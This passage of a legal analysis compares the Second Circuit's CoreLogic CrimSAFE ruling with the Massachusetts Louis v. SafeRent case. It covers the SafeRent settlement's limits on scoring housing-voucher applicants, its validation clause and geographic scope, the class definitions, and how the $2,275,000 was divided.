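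The U.S. Department of Justice had instead asked in its brief for the case to be sent back so that Bryant could examine how often WinnResidential departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations at its building and whether specific features of the product produced racial disparities. It argued that landlords would have little reason to buy a screening product that had no influence on their decisions. This is a fair point, but the Second Circuit's test requires more than influence.

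The court did not decide whether WinnResidential's own criteria had an unlawful disparate impact, or whether the Supreme Court's phrase "robust causality" makes the test stricter, as some other appeals courts have suggested. It treated causation as a finding of fact that it would overturn only for clear error, so a trial judge with different evidence could reach a different result.

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center could not stay in the case because it had based its standing on money it spent opposing the defendant's conduct. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing this way. The Somerville agency would probably have had a stronger claim to standing, since it helps clients find apartments and the screening interfered with that work. But Kelley ruled before the 2024 decision, and a later court might have been more sceptical of the agency's claim.

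CoreLogic also avoided the only penalty from the trial. Bryant (2023), in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, had awarded Mikhail Arroyo $4,000 under a credit-reporting law because the company obstructed his mother's request for his file. The appeals court reversed the award because she had never sent valid proof that she was his legal conservator.

### Would the same reasoning protect the SafeRent Score?

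Massachusetts is in the First Circuit, so its courts may find the Second Circuit's opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it. The two products also differ in ways that matter under the opinion's own reasoning:

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider receives | Criminal records that match its settings | A number from 200 to 800 and a result |
| Who chooses the criteria | The provider, from CoreLogic's categories | SafeRent; the provider chooses a minimum score |
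| Unfavourable result | "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to check | "Decline" |
| Access to the underlying records | Full access by default | None to the detailed records, according to the plaintiffs |
| Basis for the ruling | Evidence at trial, reviewed on appeal | Allegations that the judge had to assume were true |
| Result | Company not liable under the FHA | Claims proceeded, then settled |

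In the Connecticut case, Mikhail Arroyo's report gave a credit result, "Accept with Conditions", alongside the criminal result, "Record(s) Found". Bryant noted that credit results could also say "decline", and took the contrast as a sign that "Record(s) Found" was not a decision. By that reasoning, a "decline" from the SafeRent Score looks much more like a decision.

The strongest argument for treating the score differently is that its criteria came from SafeRent. A WinnResidential executive who thought shoplifting charges irrelevant could enter a zero in the grid, but a housing provider that thought store-card debts irrelevant could not remove them from the SafeRent Score. Suppose 100 people apply and the provider can set the minimum score to refuse either 20 or 30 of them. The provider controls how many it refuses, but SafeRent's formula ranks the applicants and so determines which ones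 fall below the minimum. The plaintiffs' complaint was about which applicants were refused. A provider that never examines how the score is produced could plausibly be a "mere conduit" for SafeRent's criteria.

SafeRent would have two good replies. First, its customers made the final decision on each application, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit counted that decision among the steps that separated CoreLogic from the harm. Second, its customers had some choice of formula, since SafeRent sold a No-Credit Model in Massachusetts. If that model left out credit data, a provider that bought a different one chose to count credit, much as WinnResidential chose to count shoplifting charges.

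The first reply may exclude too many defendants. If any later decision by someone else broke the causal chain, an insurer could never make housing unavailable, because the lender decides whether to go ahead without insurance. Yet the opinion cites the insurance cases with approval to show that defendants other than housing providers can be sued. It does not explain how those cases fit with its rule about the first step. A court in Massachusetts could reasonably conclude that the rule protects a company only if its customers exercise real judgment rather than simply apply its result.

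The plaintiffs would have needed evidence that housing providers simply followed SafeRent's recommendations, such as figures on how often they accepted someone whom SafeRent had marked "decline". The Connecticut trial shows how risky this would have been. The allegation that CoreLogic hid the records looked damning in 2019, but the trial showed that the customer had restricted access itself. Louis and Douglas's similar allegation about credit and eviction records was never tested.

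The argument that the housing provider makes the final decision was weaker against the state claims. Aiding and abetting requires someone else to commit the violation, so the provider's final say is not a defence in itself. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove that the provider's use of the score was unlawful and that SafeRent's part in it amounted to aiding.

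## What the settlement requires and what it paid

After Kelley's July 2023 ruling, the two sides tried mediation rather than going straight to discovery. The mediator was Diane Welsh, a retired federal magistrate judge from Pennsylvania. They met her on 6 November 2023, and SafeRent agreed in principle to change how it handled voucher holders. The parties negotiated the exact wording and the money until 22 December, when they signed a preliminary memorandum. They negotiated the lawyers' fee last, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes*. They filed the full agreement on 28 March 2024.

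A judge has to approve a class settlement because it binds people who took no part in the negotiations. Kelley gave preliminary approval on 25 April in the *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) and ordered notices sent to possible class members. SafeRent could have cancelled the deal if more than 50 of them had opted out. Kelley held a hearing on 18 November and gave final approval two days later. No class member objected. One person outside the class did, and Kelley found that the checks on who had held a voucher addressed the objection.

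### The new rules for voucher holders

Section 3.5 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) sets out the changes, which depend on the version of the score a housing provider uses.

For providers that use the Affordable Model, SafeRent may no longer report a SafeRent Score or any other tenant screening score, or send an accept/decline recommendation based on one. It sends the underlying information instead. This clause makes no exception for applicants without vouchers, so Affordable Model reports no longer include a score for any applicant.

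A housing provider that uses the Market Model or the No-Credit Model must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a federal or state housing voucher in connection with the rental. Without that certification, the provider gets the same report without a score or recommendation. Both rules apply to any comparable model SafeRent creates later, so the company cannot avoid them by renaming a product. SafeRent must also train or instruct providers on how the three models differ and what has changed.

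A building would no longer see a score for the hypothetical tenant from earlier, whose 430 meant a "decline". If it used the Affordable Model, it would see only her records. The same would be true if it used the Market Model, since it could not truthfully certify that she had no voucher. Its staff would have to decide how much her two card debts matter when the voucher pays most of her rent. Most of her rent payments would still be missing from the file, so she would need references from landlords, as Louis had. The building could still refuse her because of the debts, but it could not cite a SafeRent Score as the reason.

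The certification relies on housing providers to be truthful. SafeRent does not have to investigate whether an applicant plans to use a voucher. Housing providers did not sign the agreement, and it sets no penalty for a false certification, although a provider that lied to get a score might create evidence against itself under Massachusetts law. The certification also mentions only federal and state vouchers, while the settlement classes include holders of any "publicly funded" voucher. A voucher funded entirely by a city therefore appears to fall outside the certification.

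### What SafeRent can still sell

SafeRent can still give housing providers a voucher holder's credit and public records. It can also give them an ordinary credit score from another company, such as a FICO score or a VantageScore, as long as it names the source. The agreement defines a credit score as a prediction of how someone will handle borrowed money, and states that such a score is not a tenant screening score.

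Under the settlement, a housing provider could still set its own minimum credit score for voucher holders. This is the settlement's largest gap, because the plaintiffs objected mainly to the use of credit history. Based on the Urban Institute medians the plaintiffs cited, a minimum of 620 would exclude more than half of Black consumers and well under half of White consumers. An ordinary credit score also doesn't account for the voucher, and it may include even less rental history than the SafeRent Score did.

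The provider would at least choose the criterion itself, which would make the provider easier to hold responsible. SafeRent would be harder to sue, because its position would be closer to its position in the Connecticut case, which it won.

The agreement is less clear about whether SafeRent could apply the provider's minimum credit score and send back "decline". It bans recommendations only if they are based on a tenant screening score. But its definition of a tenant screening score includes any "rating" that SafeRent creates to represent an applicant's likely behavior as a tenant, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could argue that "decline" is such a rating.

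Applicants without vouchers, including Black and Hispanic applicants, can still receive scores under the Market and No-Credit models. The lawsuit made no claims on their behalf, so the settlement could hardly have compensated them.

### Bringing back a score

During the five years, SafeRent can reintroduce a score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, finds it "valid when used for voucher-holders". SafeRent and the plaintiffs' lawyers can agree to have a similar organisation validate it instead. If another company makes the score, that company can have it validated by any organisation both sides accept, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may not unreasonably reject one that is legitimate and reliable.

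The agreement does not define "valid". It could mean that the score predicts which voucher holders will break their leases, that it does not disproportionately exclude Black and Hispanic voucher holders, or both. A score could pass the first test and fail the second. The first test would require data on how voucher holders' leases turned out, and the second would require their recorded or estimated race. SafeRent had recorded neither race nor voucher status, so it would have to get much of this data from housing providers or housing agencies.

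### Massachusetts or the whole country?

Accounts differ on where the new rules apply. The Verge reported that SafeRent would stop showing scores for voucher holders "nationwide", in an article reposted by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The firm's case page, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, describes the settlement as protecting voucher holders in Massachusetts.

The text favours The Verge's reading. Section 3.5 applies to "SafeRent customers" and names no state. Elsewhere the drafters wrote "in Massachusetts" when they wanted that limit, as in both class definitions and the clause specifying which applicants' names SafeRent had to hand over. SafeRent could point to the opening recitals, which describe a dispute about Massachusetts applicants and form part of the contract, but they are a weak basis for adding a limit that section 3.5 lacks. The plaintiffs'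 lawyers' memorandum also described the benefits as going to Massachusetts applicants, perhaps because Kelley had to decide whether the deal was fair to the class, and everyone in the class had applied for housing there.

Enforcement is narrower because the agreement is between SafeRent and the Massachusetts classes. A voucher holder in Ohio who received a low score would probably have no right to enforce it and would have to hope that the classes' lawyers took up the problem.

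### Compliance since 2024

SafeRent had to start following the new rules by 28 March 2025, twelve months after the agreement took effect between the parties. The five-year term runs from the day SafeRent certifies to the plaintiffs' lawyers that it has made the changes. If it certified on the last permitted day, the rules expire in March 2030.

There appears to be no public record of that certification, but this is weak evidence of non-compliance because SafeRent had to send it to the lawyers, not the court. There also appears to be no public record of the National Fair Housing Alliance or another organisation validating a score. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reported no further developments as of May 2025 and described the settlement as "presumably still in force". Kelley's court kept the power to enforce the agreement for five years from the certification, so the plaintiffs'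 lawyers can return to court if they find that SafeRent is still scoring voucher holders.

### Who was in the class

The agreement created two overlapping classes, both limited to voucher holders who were denied housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent Score. The income-based class covers people of any race who were denied between 25 May 2021 and 25 April 2024. The race-based class covers only Black and Hispanic people but starts a year earlier. The start dates are one and two years before the plaintiffs sued, presumably because of the time limits for state and federal claims. Metropolitan rejected Louis on 27 May 2021, so she qualified for the income-based class by two days.

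SafeRent could not identify which applicants were class members. It could list only the people behind the more than 18,000 applications that had scored too low for an "accept" by late September 2023. Some of them had received "accept with conditions" and may well have got the apartment. SafeRent removed duplicate applications, tried to estimate how many of the remaining applicants had vouchers and how many were Black or Hispanic, and arrived at 3,300 to 4,200 class members. The plaintiffs' memorandum does not explain the method. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because the class period ran for another seven months after the data ended.

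The parties therefore planned to notify everyone on the list and let the class members identify themselves. Claimants had to document their voucher, or swear that they had one and allow Epiq, the company administering the settlement, to check with the housing agencies. Claimants in the race-based class also had to declare under penalty of perjury that they identified as Black or Hispanic.

Class members who did not opt out gave up their claims against SafeRent over its scores, even if they never asked for a payment. The release covers SafeRent's conduct only up to 28 March 2024, and it does not list housing providers among the parties it protects. An applicant first turned away by a provider in the summer of 2024, before SafeRent had to change anything, would get no money from the settlement but could still sue.

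### Where the money went

SafeRent agreed to pay at most $2,275,000. Of this, $1,175,000 went into a fund for the class. The fund also had to cover the cost of running the settlement and any awards to Louis and Douglas for their work on the case. The class's lawyers could request up to the remaining $1,100,000, and any part Judge Kelley didn't award them would have gone to the class.

She refused them nothing. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2024), she awarded fees and expenses that add up to exactly $1,100,000:

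| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $1,077,547.68 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $22,452.32 |
| Awards to Louis and Douglas ($10,000 each) | $20,000 |
| Notices and administration (Epiq's estimate) | $110,000 to $135,000 |
| Left for class members (estimate) | $1,020,000 to $1,045,000 |

The lawyers received about 48% of the total. Kelley assessed the fee by their hours and rates, and found both reasonable. The lawyers said their fees and costs exceeded the cap. They also won changes to SafeRent's business, so the cash total understates what they obtained, but the class members' payments were small in comparison.

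Each claimant who belonged to only one class received one share of the remaining money. Each claimant who belonged to both received one and a half shares, in return for giving up two claims. The agreement gives an example with $1,000,000 left in the fund, 400 claimants in only one class, and 400 in both. The first group would have 400 shares and the second 600, making 1,000 shares worth $1,000 each. Each claimant in one class would get $1,000, and each claimant in both would get $1,500.

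Those 800 claimants would be about a fifth to a quarter of the estimated class. If everyone in the class had claimed, equal payments would have been roughly $240 to $320 each. Under the weighting, if 4,000 people had claimed from the same $1,000,000 and half of them were in both classes, those in one class would have received $200 and those in both $300. By comparison, Louis's replacement apartment cost her $200 more every month.

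How much class members received is unclear. The plaintiffs' lawyers had promised to report the number of claimants and the payments when seeking final approval, but the final order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts gives neither figure. The order gave claimants until 9 December 2024 to finish proving that they had held vouchers. Claimants could take their money in two equal parts over two years, so that a lump sum would not disrupt their public benefits. SafeRent could not get back money from uncashed cheques.

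### The agency and Metropolitan

The Community Action Agency of Somerville settled separately. In a notice to the court, it agreed to drop its claims against SafeRent permanently if Kelley approved the class settlement, which she did (Community Action Agency of Somerville, 2024). SafeRent paid the agency an undisclosed amount, none of which came from the class fund or went to the classes' lawyers.

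Louis's claim against Metropolitan was not part of either deal. On 28 March 2024 the parties told the court in a *Joint Status Report* (2024) that she and Metropolitan were still negotiating. Her lawyers had made a new proposal on 6 March and followed up by email, but Metropolitan's lawyer did not respond until the day of the report. The plaintiffs' memorandum, filed the same day, names Douglas as the plaintiff negotiating with Metropolitan, almost certainly by mistake, since only Louis had sued Metropolitan.

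The public record does not make clear how the claim against Metropolitan ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the class settlement resolved the claims against both companies, but the agreement releases only SafeRent and its affiliates, and Kelley's final order dismisses only the claims against SafeRent. Louis and Metropolitan may have settled privately later.

### What each side said about the deal

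In the agreement, SafeRent still denied "any wrongdoing or legal liability", and both sides said they settled because of the uncertainty and cost of continuing the case. Kelley's approval order also bars anyone from treating the settlement as an admission.

Christine Webber, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, called the settlement "precedent-setting" in her firm Cohen Milstein's announcement, *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024). Todd Kaplan of Greater Boston Legal Services, who also represented the plaintiffs, said that it gave applicants "immediate relief". The settlement may influence other screening companies, but it binds only SafeRent, which had almost a year from the announcement to make the changes.

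The lawyers told Kelley that the settlement gave the classes "the full extent of injunctive relief" they could have won in court. That is an overstatement, because the agreement does not require the monitoring for racial discrimination that their complaint had asked for. Still, a trial might have ended with no order, and the settlement removed the score from voucher holders' applications years before a trial and appeals would have finished.

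The press release also misstates the time limit. According to Cohen Milstein, a new score that SafeRent wanted to use "after five years" would need independent validation. The agreement requires validation for a score used during the five years. After that, the settlement doesn't prevent SafeRent from scoring voucher holders again without anyone's approval.
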